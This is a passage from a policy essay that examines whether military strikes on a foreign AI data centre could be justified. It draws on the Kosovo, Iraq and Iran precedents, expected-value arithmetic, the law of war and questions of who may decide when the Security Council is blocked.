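| 100 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 19.8 | 4% |

Better detection alone helps little. If the agencies recognized every dangerous project but kept the same false alarm rate, the share of correct strikes in the first row would rise only from 31% to 36%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would instead raise it to 82%. A coalition should therefore care more about methods that clear innocent projects, such as inspections, than about finding more suspects.

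Nobody can measure these rates for AI. An agency can check its record on missile sites because it has learned which of its past guesses were right. No AI project has been confirmed to have caused a global catastrophe, so nobody knows what such a project looks like in advance, or whether any of the ten suspects is dangerous.

### Iraq and Iran

In March 2003 a coalition invaded Iraq over a weapons programme that did not exist. The American and British governments had said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. In February the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November without finding stockpiles, and their chief, Hans Blix, had said that they needed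 months more.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the coalition set up to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The story about mobile laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, who later admitted making it up.

The suspicion that Iraq still had chemical weapons had been reasonable. Iraq had used them in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors for years, and the coalition treated the obstruction as a sign of guilt. But the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. A government that hosts an AI project could also refuse inspection for reasons other than guilt, such as protecting commercial or military secrets. And intelligence agencies had decades of experience with chemical weapons but have almost none with dangerous AI.

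The more recent cases involve Iran, and the MIRI draft treaty cites the first of them as a precedent. On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and said it was preventing Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Nine days later the United States bombed several sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and claimed to be acting in collective self-defence of Israel. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked Iran again on a much larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump named regime change as one of the aims, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke of removing an "existential threat".

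Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, argues in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* that the 2026 attack on Iran was plainly illegal, because the Security Council had not authorized it and Iran was not attacking either of the countries that attacked it. He adds that the US director of national intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Some lawyers defended the 2025 strikes as part of a conflict between Israel and Iran already under way. Khachatryan answers that Iran's earlier actions no longer amounted to an ongoing armed attack.

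His wider objection applies directly to AI. Australia's prime minister supported the 2026 attack as a way to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan writes that if governments accept force against a capability that a state might develop, based on the attacker's own assessment, the logic "has no limiting principle". The MIRI draft sets limits, but it lets a single party decide that the evidence is credible enough to attack.

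The evidence about Iran was also much firmer than evidence about an AI project is likely to be. IAEA inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and physicists know how much a bomb needs. Governments argued mainly about Iran's intentions, but with a training run they would also argue about whether the finished system could do any harm.

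### Have lesser measures failed?

Governments tried lesser measures over Kosovo for about a year before NATO bombed. A dangerous training run might take only weeks or months, and sanctions rarely work that fast. If the coalition begins diplomacy only when it detects the run, it will probably have to choose between giving up and attacking before it has tried much else.

A coalition that wants to meet the Commission's principles on diplomacy and lesser measures therefore has to start years earlier. It could restrict sales of AI chips and track those already sold. In the test case, the host has perhaps 200,000 chips, so such controls either came too late or failed. The coalition would still have to try sanctions despite the veto, because states can impose their own without the Security Council.

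The coalition would also have to offer the host something. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could attract new members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Their draft treaty also provides for inspections within 24 hours of a formal call, by inspectors both sides approve, and for asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A host that has not joined the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors, but the coalition could offer it the same terms and pay for the visit. If the host refused fair terms several times, the coalition could more credibly say that it had tried diplomacy, although, as Iraq showed, refusal would not prove that the danger was real.

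Sabotage is a step between sanctions and bombing. Barnett and Scher describe a ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting an AI model) and ends with destroying data centres or the factories that supply them. A cyberattack might delay a training run without killing anyone. But it could still be an unlawful use of force, and it would warn the developers, who could then copy their work to another site. If the coalition kept the sabotage secret, it could not publicly say it had tried this before bombing.

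The Commission also asked whether further delay would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. To answer that, the coalition would need to know how close the run was to producing something dangerous. METR had access to a finished model and the developer's cooperation, and its estimates still differed by a factor of more than twenty. A coalition watching from outside could hardly demonstrate that its case was urgent.

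### Would a strike stop the project?

An analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Damage to the power supply or cooling can shut down a site even when the computers survive. According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, replacement transformers and cooling systems can take months to arrive. The coalition could therefore attack the electrical equipment and leave the computer halls alone. That would probably kill fewer people, but it would only delay the project for months and would leave the chips intact.

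A strike on a data centre would be a better method than NATO's in one respect, because it would act directly on the source of the danger and would not depend on the host government changing its mind. NATO bombed Yugoslavia to put pressure on its government, whose forces went on expelling people during the bombing.

Recent wars offer some evidence of what happens after attacks on data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls the attacks unprecedented. Six months later, according to Mint's *Decoded*, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, but most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies. Mint also reports that in October 2026 Ukraine struck three data centres of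 the Russian technology company Yandex. The centres housed three supercomputers with American chips, which Russia has trouble replacing. The long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain.

Bombs would destroy an AI developer's chips but probably not its progress. Like Amazon's customers who had backups, the developer would have copies, because developers save a partly trained model as they go. Even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. The project could resume wherever its owners found enough chips, and in the test case a permanent member of the Security Council is protecting the host and might supply them. A strike could therefore stop the project only if the coalition could also keep replacement chips out of the country.

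An attack can also strengthen a government's determination. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. Some historians think the bombing persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue nuclear weapons in secret with far more staff. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the attackers decided within nine months that they needed to attack again. In an article for the Center for International Policy, Khachatryan cites analysts who fear the second war will make Iran more determined to get a bomb.

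An AI developer that expected another strike might move to a hidden site and spend less time on safety to finish sooner. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they realize what is at stake. A delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control dangerous AI systems, or if diplomats used it to reach an agreement.

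### The harm a strike would do

A data centre employs few people for its size, and the coalition could warn them to leave. A warning would give the host's air defences time to prepare. It would still be less of a disadvantage than in most attacks, because nobody can move 200,000 chips in a few hours. With a warning, the coalition could probably keep direct deaths far below the roughly 500 civilians NATO killed.

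The indirect harm is harder to limit. Anne-Marie Buzatu describes how the Iranian strikes disrupted banking, payments, transport and food delivery in the Emirates and Bahrain. In 2021 an accidental fire at a French data centre took more than 3.6 million web pages offline (Opinio Juris, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). A site built only for training would host fewer such services, but an attacker might not know what else ran there. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that cloud computing is often opaque "even to providers themselves".

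The law of war poses a more basic problem, because it allows attacks only on military objectives. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, notes that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target's military role before striking, and must treat the target as civilian if they lack enough information. She and the other lawyers who wrote about the Amazon strikes were considering data centres that may support an army in an existing war. She leaves aside the legal questions raised by striking facilities in other countries.

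A private company's training run may contribute nothing to military action, however reckless it is. If so, the data centre is a civilian object, and attacking it would break the ordinary law of war whatever the coalition's reasons for using force. The coalition could reply that the law also considers an object's purpose, meaning its intended future use. That would cover a system that the host's army planned to use in battle, but not one that a company hoped to sell to hospitals and banks. The legal case for a strike would then be stronger against a military project than against a careless commercial one, even if the commercial one were more likely to end in catastrophe.

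The Commission asked humanitarian interveners to follow stricter rules than the law of war requires, whereas a coalition that bombed a commercial data centre would be asking to follow looser rules than that law.

The coalition would have less trouble with the duty to rebuild, because it would not have to rebuild a country as NATO's members did after the Kosovo war. It could repair the power supply, restore any civilian services it had interrupted and give the host country supervised access to computing for safe uses. It could not restore the training site, because that would bring back the danger.

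All of this assumes the host and its allies do not strike back. Iran attacked the Amazon sites in response to the American and Israeli war. Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, later threatened to attack American economic targets, including AI data centres, if the war resumed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*. The coalition's own data centres would be just as exposed as the one it bombed, and a host that is a permanent member of the Security Council would also have nuclear weapons.

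### Does the arithmetic favour a strike?

A strike is worthwhile only if the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that the strike prevents it and by the harm the catastrophe would do, exceeds the harm the strike causes. Suppose the strike has a 30% chance of preventing the catastrophe for good. Suppose it also has a 1% risk of starting a war that kills a million people, which comes to 10,000 expected deaths. These numbers are invented too, and the strike itself would add few deaths to that total. The table gives the expected number of deaths that the strike prevents.

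| Chance that the project would cause a catastrophe | Deaths prevented if the catastrophe would kill 10 million | Deaths prevented if it would kill all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1% | 30,000 | 24 million |
| 10% | 300,000 | 240 million |

If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the strike would prevent more expected harm than it causes at any probability above about 0.33%. The decision to bomb would therefore depend on whether the probability was 0.8%, as in the earlier example, or 0.1%, and no intelligence agency can measure that difference.

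If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the strike passes the harm test once its probability reaches one in 240,000. A threshold that low rules out very few strikes, because it is hard to prove that any advanced AI project is safer than that. A coalition that followed the calculation would have to bomb projects that were almost certainly harmless. Some philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs every other consideration.

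A risk of nuclear war changes the result. If the strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, the expected death toll from war is 5 million, and the strike fails in every row for the smaller catastrophe. If the project threatens extinction, the strike still passes in the 1% row but fails in the 0.1% row. Bombing the same data centre could therefore pass in one country and fail in another, depending on who protects the host.

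The calculation also compares a strike with doing nothing, whereas a coalition should compare it with the best alternative, which might be sabotage or tighter chip controls. It leaves out the chance that an attack makes later projects more secretive and more dangerous, and it gives no weight to the rule against force, which mistaken strikes would weaken.

The two calculations also support conflicting conclusions. The agencies in the first calculation were right about only 31% of the projects they flagged. Yet a 31% chance of a catastrophe is far above every break-even point in the second, except where the smaller catastrophe is weighed against a risk of nuclear war. A coalition that acted on these figures would bomb every flagged project, knowing that more than two-thirds were harmless. The Commission's thresholds instead require a severe harm that outsiders can verify before anyone weighs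 the benefits and harms of using force. This makes it harder for a government to justify force with numbers it chose itself.

### Waiting for proof

Supporters of a strike can answer that waiting until the Commission's threshold is met would be fatal in this case. In Kosovo, other states could wait for evidence and still save most of the people at risk, because killing a population takes time. If a superintelligent system got out of control, the first unmistakable evidence might come too late for people to stop it.

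Scher and colleagues make a version of this argument. They write that researchers have no reliable way to predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous capabilities, so governments should stop such systems before anyone trains them. Training is comparatively simple to prevent because it takes thousands of specialized chips in places governments can find. Once a dangerous system exists, governments also have to control everyone who might run it, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Bombing the data centre where developers trained it would achieve little if they had already copied it elsewhere.

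They are right that force would work best before there is proof of harm. If they are also right about the danger, a rule that always required visible victims would forbid force in the case where it mattered most. The Commission did not consider a danger like this. The ICISS report of 2001 allowed action before the killing started if there was clear evidence that it was likely.

But President George W. Bush used the same argument wrongly about Iraq. In October 2002 he said that America could not wait for final proof, because the smoking gun "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". Waiting for a nuclear explosion would indeed have been too late, but he was wrong about Iraq's weapons. The need to act early doesn't make a forecast more accurate and, if anything, means acting on weaker evidence.

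It also supports early measures of every kind, most of which do not involve bombs. Chip controls and inspections are available years before a dangerous training run begins, and a mistaken inspection does far less harm than a mistaken strike. A government that says the danger is too urgent to wait for proof, but did not support those measures earlier, has a weak claim that force is its last resort.

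A coalition could improve its case by agreeing in advance on conditions outsiders can check, such as a training run above a published size, a refusal to admit neutral inspectors, and an earlier incident in which the developer lost control of its systems. It could then document the host's actions, much as monitors documented the killings at Račak. This evidence would show that the host had taken risks and exceeded limits it had never accepted, but not that anyone had suffered the severe abuse the Commission required or that a catastrophe was coming.

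## Who may decide when the Security Council is blocked

A coalition can publish its conditions for using force years in advance, but someone still has to decide whether a particular project meets them. The UN Charter gives that decision to the Security Council, but in the test case a permanent member has vetoed every resolution. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos ask "Who will decide?" about humanitarian intervention and reject all three possible answers.

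According to one argument, if every state decides for itself, the right to use force is unregulated again. If the Council first has to confirm that the conditions for using force exist, a permanent member can veto that finding. If another organization decides, its decision contradicts the Charter, and the use of force then depends on that organization's opinion of its own case.

The objection that a substitute for the Security Council would itself violate the Charter is hard to answer if a coalition claims a legal right to intervene without the Council. It is weaker against a claim of legitimacy, because a coalition that calls its strike "illegal but legitimate" has already admitted to violating the Charter. It matters more whether the substitute would stop a bad strike that a single government would have carried out.

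### The General Assembly

In November 1950, when Soviet vetoes were blocking the Council over the Korean War, the General Assembly gave itself a larger role by passing a resolution known as "Uniting for Peace". If a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can now have the Assembly meet in emergency session within 24 hours. The Assembly, where no state has a veto, can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. The recommendation would not be binding, but it would show that the coalition had persuaded states outside it.

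The Uniting for Peace resolution would not help much with an AI project. It lets the General Assembly recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a training run that has hurt nobody is at most a threat to the peace. Governments could adopt a broader resolution, but they would be changing the rules in the middle of a crisis. Lawyers also dispute whether the Assembly can make force lawful at all, since the ICJ advised in 1962 that only the Security Council can require coercive enforcement.

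The General Assembly opened eleven emergency special sessions between 1956 and 2022. The first dealt with the Suez crisis, after Britain and France had vetoed a Council resolution. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent peacekeepers with Egypt's consent, though American financial pressure probably did more to make the two countries withdraw. In March 2022 it voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the war continued. The Assembly came closest to recommending force in February 1951, when it found that China had committed aggression in Korea and asked states to keep helping the UN force there, which was already fighting on the Council's recommendation.

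In the test case, the votes of all sixty treaty states would be enough to approve a strike only if no more than thirty states voted against it. Forty votes against, equal to a third of the Non-Aligned Movement's current membership, would defeat the proposal.

### Regional organizations

The African Union has the strongest intervention rule of any regional body. Under Article 4(h) of its founding treaty, adopted in 2000, it may intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Its heads of state decide, by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. Members accepted this when they joined, so a government facing intervention could not complain that outsiders had invented the rule. The UN Charter still requires the Security Council's permission for such an intervention.

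The African Union has never used its Article 4(h) power to intervene against a government's will. In December 2015, after months of political killings in Burundi, its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and threatened to invoke the article if Burundi kept the force out. Burundi refused to admit it, and the following month the Union's heads of state decided not to send it.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which began as an economic bloc, sent troops without the Council's prior approval. In August 1990 a Nigerian-led force landed in Liberia, where rebels had almost overthrown President Samuel Doe. In February 1998 Nigerian-led troops drove out the junta that had overthrown Sierra Leone's elected president, although the Council had authorized ECOWAS only to enforce an embargo. The Council praised both operations, and Belgium cited them before the ICJ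 as precedents for Kosovo.

Neither the Liberian nor the Sierra Leonean operation is much of a precedent for bombing a data centre. Liberia's President Doe and Sierra Leone's ousted president had both asked for help, and no permanent member tried to stop either operation. The decisions were not models of collective judgement either, since Burkina Faso openly opposed the Liberian operation and Nigeria supplied most of the troops for both. The results were mixed. Liberia's war continued for years, and rebels attacked Sierra Leone's capital again in January 1999 and killed thousands of people.

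A regional body would most help a coalition acting against an AI project if the state hosting the project belonged to that body and had accepted its authority in advance. Neighbouring states would have reason to be careful, because they would suffer much of the harm if the host or its allies struck back. But being neighbours gives them no special right to judge a danger to the whole world.

### Alliances

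NATO decided by consensus, so any of its 19 members could have stopped the bombing of Yugoslavia. Greece refused to take part, repeatedly asked for the strikes to end and openly considered a veto, but never used it. All 19 governments had to keep agreeing for eleven weeks, a restraint that a state acting alone does not face.

Consensus can also hide disagreement, because a government that keeps quiet for the sake of unity counts as agreeing. In April 1999 Italy's foreign minister told his parliament that the allies had no agreed legal basis for such missions. Allies also agree partly because they are allies. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos record that during the bombing Mary Robinson, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, complained that NATO "remains the sole judge" of what it could bomb.

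### A treaty body

Treaty organizations are better at establishing facts. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors and a board of 35 states, none of which has a veto. On 12 June 2025 the board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations on nuclear inspections. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The board had not recommended force and had no power to authorize it, but its finding made the attack easier to justify. If a treaty body for AI found that a project exceeded the treaty's limit, a member could also treat the finding as permission to bomb the project.

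Treaty bodies normally respond to a breach by withdrawing privileges. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

The host in the test case never joined the AI treaty, so it cannot have violated it. The treaty body could still publish what it knew about the size of the run and the host's refusal to admit inspectors. But its members have already decided that such runs are dangerous, so they are not neutral judges of an outsider. Another weakness of the MIRI draft treaty is that its Executive Council reviews a strike only after one party has begun it.

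A coalition would do best to combine these bodies. Inspectors from states outside the coalition could establish the facts, the Assembly could vote on whether those facts justified force, and each coalition member could veto targets. The strike would still be illegal, but several groups with different interests would have had a chance to stop it.

### The test case under the Commission's principles

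The coalition does better than NATO on the fifth principle, recourse to the UN. It asked the Council to act and a permanent member vetoed the resolution, whereas NATO never put a resolution on force to a vote. After a veto, the fifth principle does not require the coalition to go to the General Assembly, but it should do so anyway because an emergency session can meet within a day.

Twenty-five states deciding together would meet the seventh principle, which requires several states and a multilateral decision. But thirty-five other members of the same treaty stayed out, although they too think such runs are dangerous enough to ban. If those members doubt the evidence or the wisdom of bombing, outsiders have good reason to share their doubts, and the coalition should have to explain why most of the treaty's members did not join.

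The eighth principle, on UN censure, is harder to satisfy in the Assembly, where no coalition member can veto a condemnation. In 1983 the United States invaded Grenada at the request of a group of Caribbean states and vetoed a Council resolution against the invasion. The Assembly then voted 108 to 9 to deplore the invasion.

A coalition that accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in the hope of lenient treatment would be inviting a ruling that its strike was illegal. On a literal reading, it could then fail the eighth principle because it had submitted to the Court. A more sensible reading would count it against the coalition if it ignored an order to stop, but would not count a finding of illegality if the coalition had already admitted the breach.

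### How much support is enough?

Support from other states can make a strike more legitimate, both as evidence that the coalition is right and as a form of consent from people the decision affects.

Support from many governments is good evidence only if they reach their judgements separately. In 2003 the United States listed more than forty countries in its coalition against Iraq, but most had little intelligence of their own about Iraq's weapons, so their number added little evidence. Similarly, twenty-five states that relied on one intelligence agency's report about a data centre would in effect offer one opinion.

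Consent matters more for AI than it did for Kosovo, because if an AI system could kill everyone, every state has an interest both in stopping it and in avoiding a great-power war over a strike against it. Counting states is a crude measure of consent, since Nauru and India each count once, but it is the UN's method.

| Group | States | Share of UN members at the time |
|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1999 | 19 | 10% |
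| Non-Aligned Movement, 1999 | 114 | about 60% |
| Test case: coalition | 25 | 13% |
| Test case: all treaty members | 60 | 31% |
| Vote deploring the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 141 | 73% |

By this measure the test coalition is hardly stronger than NATO was. But the figure for the Non-Aligned Movement overstates the opposition to NATO. Although the movement objected as a body, four of its five members then on the Council (Bahrain, Gabon, Gambia and Malaysia) were among the twelve states that voted against condemning the bombing. Those votes did not always mean support, since Gabon had opposed the attacks two days earlier.

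No rule sets how much support is enough, so any standard is a proposal. A sensible one is two-thirds of the states that vote in the Assembly, because governments already use that share for important decisions. A coalition with less support could still have a good argument for using force, but it could not claim to be acting for the world.

The coalition should also come from several regions, including the host's. NATO's support came mostly from Europe and North America. The Rio Group, a mainly Latin American bloc, regretted the bombing as a breach of the Charter's rules on regional action, and India called it unprovoked aggression. Twenty-five states that included Brazil, Indonesia and two of the host's neighbours would have a better claim than twenty-five members of one alliance.

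Support from rivals counts most, because a rival has little reason to help cover up a pretext. In November 1990 the Soviet Union voted to authorize force against Iraq, a country it had armed for years, and the vote made it much harder to dismiss the war over Kuwait as an American project. A coalition to stop a dangerous AI project would be similarly hard to dismiss if it included both the United States and China. But if the vetoing state is the coalition's main rival, its objection is weak evidence that the strike is wrong, since it might object to anything the coalition did.

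### When the host has a veto

If the data centre were instead in the United States or China, which host the leading AI projects, the host would veto any resolution against itself. The Assembly could still vote, but its vote would not protect the coalition from retaliation by a nuclear power. The leading projects may become more concentrated in these two countries. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

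The Independent International Commission on Kosovo predicted that no effective intervention would take place if it risked a major war among nuclear states. The commission did not make this one of its eleven principles, but its advice depended on that prediction. It concluded that equal cases would not be treated equally, so governments could either prohibit humanitarian intervention altogether or accept that states would carry it out selectively. The ICISS report of 2001 ruled out force against the permanent members for similar reasons.

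A strike on a weaker host can carry the same risk if a nuclear power protects that host. In June 1999, just after the bombing of Yugoslavia ended, Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO's forces reached it. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways. General Mike Jackson refused, telling Clark he would not start a third world war for him. Russia had protected Yugoslavia at the UN without fighting for it, and a coalition bombing a data centre would have to guess whether the host's protector would also stay out of the fighting.

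So the Kosovo model applies only to host countries that are fairly weak and whose friends will not fight for them. In late 2026 the most advanced AI projects are not in such countries.

### Does selectivity destroy legitimacy?

In ordinary humanitarian cases, intervening in some crises but not others does not undermine the case for acting. Outside states' failure to save people in Rwanda did not make Kosovo's Albanians less worth protecting, and a state that rescues one population does some good even if it abandons another.

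The good done by a selective strike on an AI project depends on the projects left standing. Suppose three projects, one each in a weak state, the United States and China, could each cause the same global catastrophe. Destroying the weak state's project saves people only if neither of the others causes the catastrophe anyway. If each of those two independently has a 10% chance of causing it, the strike has 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the value it would have if they did not exist. At 50% each it has 25%, and at 90% each it has 1%.

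These numbers are invented, and they ignore the delay that a strike might cause if the weak state's project would have finished first. But they suggest that people who are almost certain that superintelligence would be fatal have the least to gain from bombing a minor project while the leading ones continue. Leaving the leading projects alone reduces the benefit much less for someone who thinks each project is only moderately dangerous.

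Selectivity also affects what other governments believe about the coalition's motives. The Commission wrote that states the West had colonized or dominated suspected humanitarian intervention of being "a new name for Western domination". A strike by the leading AI powers on a poorer country's data centre would invite the same suspicion, and their leaders have supplied evidence for it. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for superintelligence, his preferred term for AI.

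Unequal rules can still be legitimate if the weaker states accept them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. These members accepted this in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament. Many complain that the five have not kept that promise, but they did agree to the treaty, whereas the host in the test case has signed no comparable agreement.

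The coalition's legitimacy therefore depends on whether the great powers obey the limit themselves. If they do, and admit inspectors to prove it, a coalition that bombs only a weak violator is enforcing a common rule unevenly, which reduces its legitimacy but does not destroy it. If great powers in the coalition go on training systems above the limit, the strike mainly protects their lead. A coalition of smaller states that had stopped such training at home would fall between these two cases. Its motives would be credible, but it would have to explain how bombing one site makes people safer while the United States and China continue the training.

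### Who decides about AI now

No international body can order an AI project to stop. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientific experts on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but both are advisory and confined to non-military matters. The panel might one day help establish facts about a suspect project. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026 that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported.

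The United States and China have been trying to talk directly about AI, with little result so far. Their first official talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people who attended as saying that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls on chips. That November the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

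Interest revived in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release because of the model's hacking abilities. In May, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). They reaffirmed the agreement at a second summit in September. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

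For the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be likely to trigger a warning. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, suspected that the September summit had already achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow.

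As of 21 November 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the US-China AI dialogue has met. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said earlier that month that it had been established and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries' new Board of Trade, by contrast, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

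Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting, summarized in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported no details of their content or the timing of negotiations. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

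None of this limits what either country may build. Bessent said one aim of the May talks was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and the two governments may well find it easier to restrain others than themselves. If they extended that approach to other countries, they could propose a Council resolution authorizing force against a third country's project while continuing their own. Unless Britain, France or Russia vetoed the resolution, a strike would be legal but much harder to call legitimate.

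## The objection that the precedent invites abuse

Even a strike that did more good than harm could be a mistake if it made later wars easier to start. Critics of NATO's intervention in Kosovo raised this objection from the beginning.

1. If states tolerate an illegal war because it did good, other governments can cite it.
2. Citing it lowers the cost of their own illegal wars, because they meet less condemnation abroad and less dissent at home.
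3. More of those wars will be pretexts, fought for another aim than the stated one, than rescues.
4. So states should not tolerate the breach, even when it does good.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. One large rescue can save more people than several small pretextual wars kill, so what matters is the harm those wars do, not how many there are. Even if a government that stops a massacre is not to blame for what other governments do with its example, as some people would argue, it can foresee how they will use it, and the people who die in later wars matter as much as those it saves.

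Davit Khachatryan's article on the war against Iran, written for the Center for International Policy, also discussed the American raid on Caracas in January 2026, which captured Venezuela's president. "Every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available," he warned, and he listed China, Russia and India among the states watching. Governments can accept a precedent by keeping quiet. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the attack was lawful.

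### Can a state refuse to set a precedent?

Some NATO governments saw the danger and tried to prevent it. In October 1998, when NATO authorized air strikes five months before it began them, the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told his parliament that "NATO's decision must not become a precedent". The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, called Kosovo an exceptional combination of circumstances. Michael Matheson, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, later explained that the United States had wanted to avoid a doctrine that might "later haunt the Alliance if misused by others".

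In May 1999 Belgium told the ICJ that there was no shortage of precedents for humanitarian intervention, but in September it told the UN General Assembly that Kosovo should not become a precedent.

Lowe, the Oxford lawyer, doubted that states could avoid setting a precedent by denying that they were setting one. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, following him, joke that declaring you are not creating a precedent is the surest way to create one.

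On 26 August 2008, as Lowe had feared, Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. Western governments had called Kosovo a special case, and Medvedev answered that every case was special: "A special case in Kosovo, a special case in Abkhazia and South Ossetia," the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2008) reported.

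Lowe was right about politics, but the denials helped keep Kosovo from starting a new customary rule. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos go further and conclude that the war is a precedent *against* a right of humanitarian intervention. A government can still cite Kosovo in a speech to justify its own war.

### Two Kosovo precedents

Medvedev was talking about Kosovo's independence, not the bombing. Kosovo had declared independence from Serbia on 17 February 2008, and the United States, Britain and France recognized it within days, without Serbia's agreement or a Security Council decision on the question. The 1999 bombing raised the question of when a state may attack another, while the 2008 declaration raised the question of when part of a state may leave it. Someone can accept NATO's war and reject Kosovo's independence, or the reverse, so it matters which of the two Russia has cited.

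South Ossetia and Abkhazia had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and Russian peacekeepers were stationed in both. On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgia shelled the South Ossetian capital, Tskhinvali, and Russia sent in its army. In *Statement by President of Russia Dmitry Medvedev*, Medvedev (2008) accused Georgia's president of choosing genocide and said that recognizing the two regions' independence was the only way to save lives. He did not mention the 1999 bombing, and he mentioned Kosovo's independence only once, to say that Russia had kept calling for talks even after it.

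According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Russian Federation* (2008), Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, conceded in New York the same day that Kosovo's independence had "created certain dynamics" but said that Russia's decision was "not tit for tat". He thought the two Georgian regions had a much stronger legal case than Kosovo, which Russia would not recognize.

A European Union fact-finding mission (IIFFMCG) later examined the war. It found that Russian officials had first claimed about 2,000 civilian deaths in South Ossetia and later reduced the figure to 162. Nobody proved an intent to commit genocide. The mission judged that Georgia's attack was illegal and that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers, but that much of the Russian campaign went far beyond defence. Russia could not rely on humanitarian intervention either, because it had consistently rejected that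 justification when NATO's defenders used it.

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in February and March 2014. On 18 March, two days after a referendum there, Putin called Kosovo's independence a precedent that Western governments had created "with their own hands" (*Address by President of the Russian Federation*). He quoted the ICJ, which had advised in 2010 that international law contained no general ban on declarations of independence. He also mocked the idea that Kosovo was special because so many people had died there, arguing that by this logic every conflict would need casualties.

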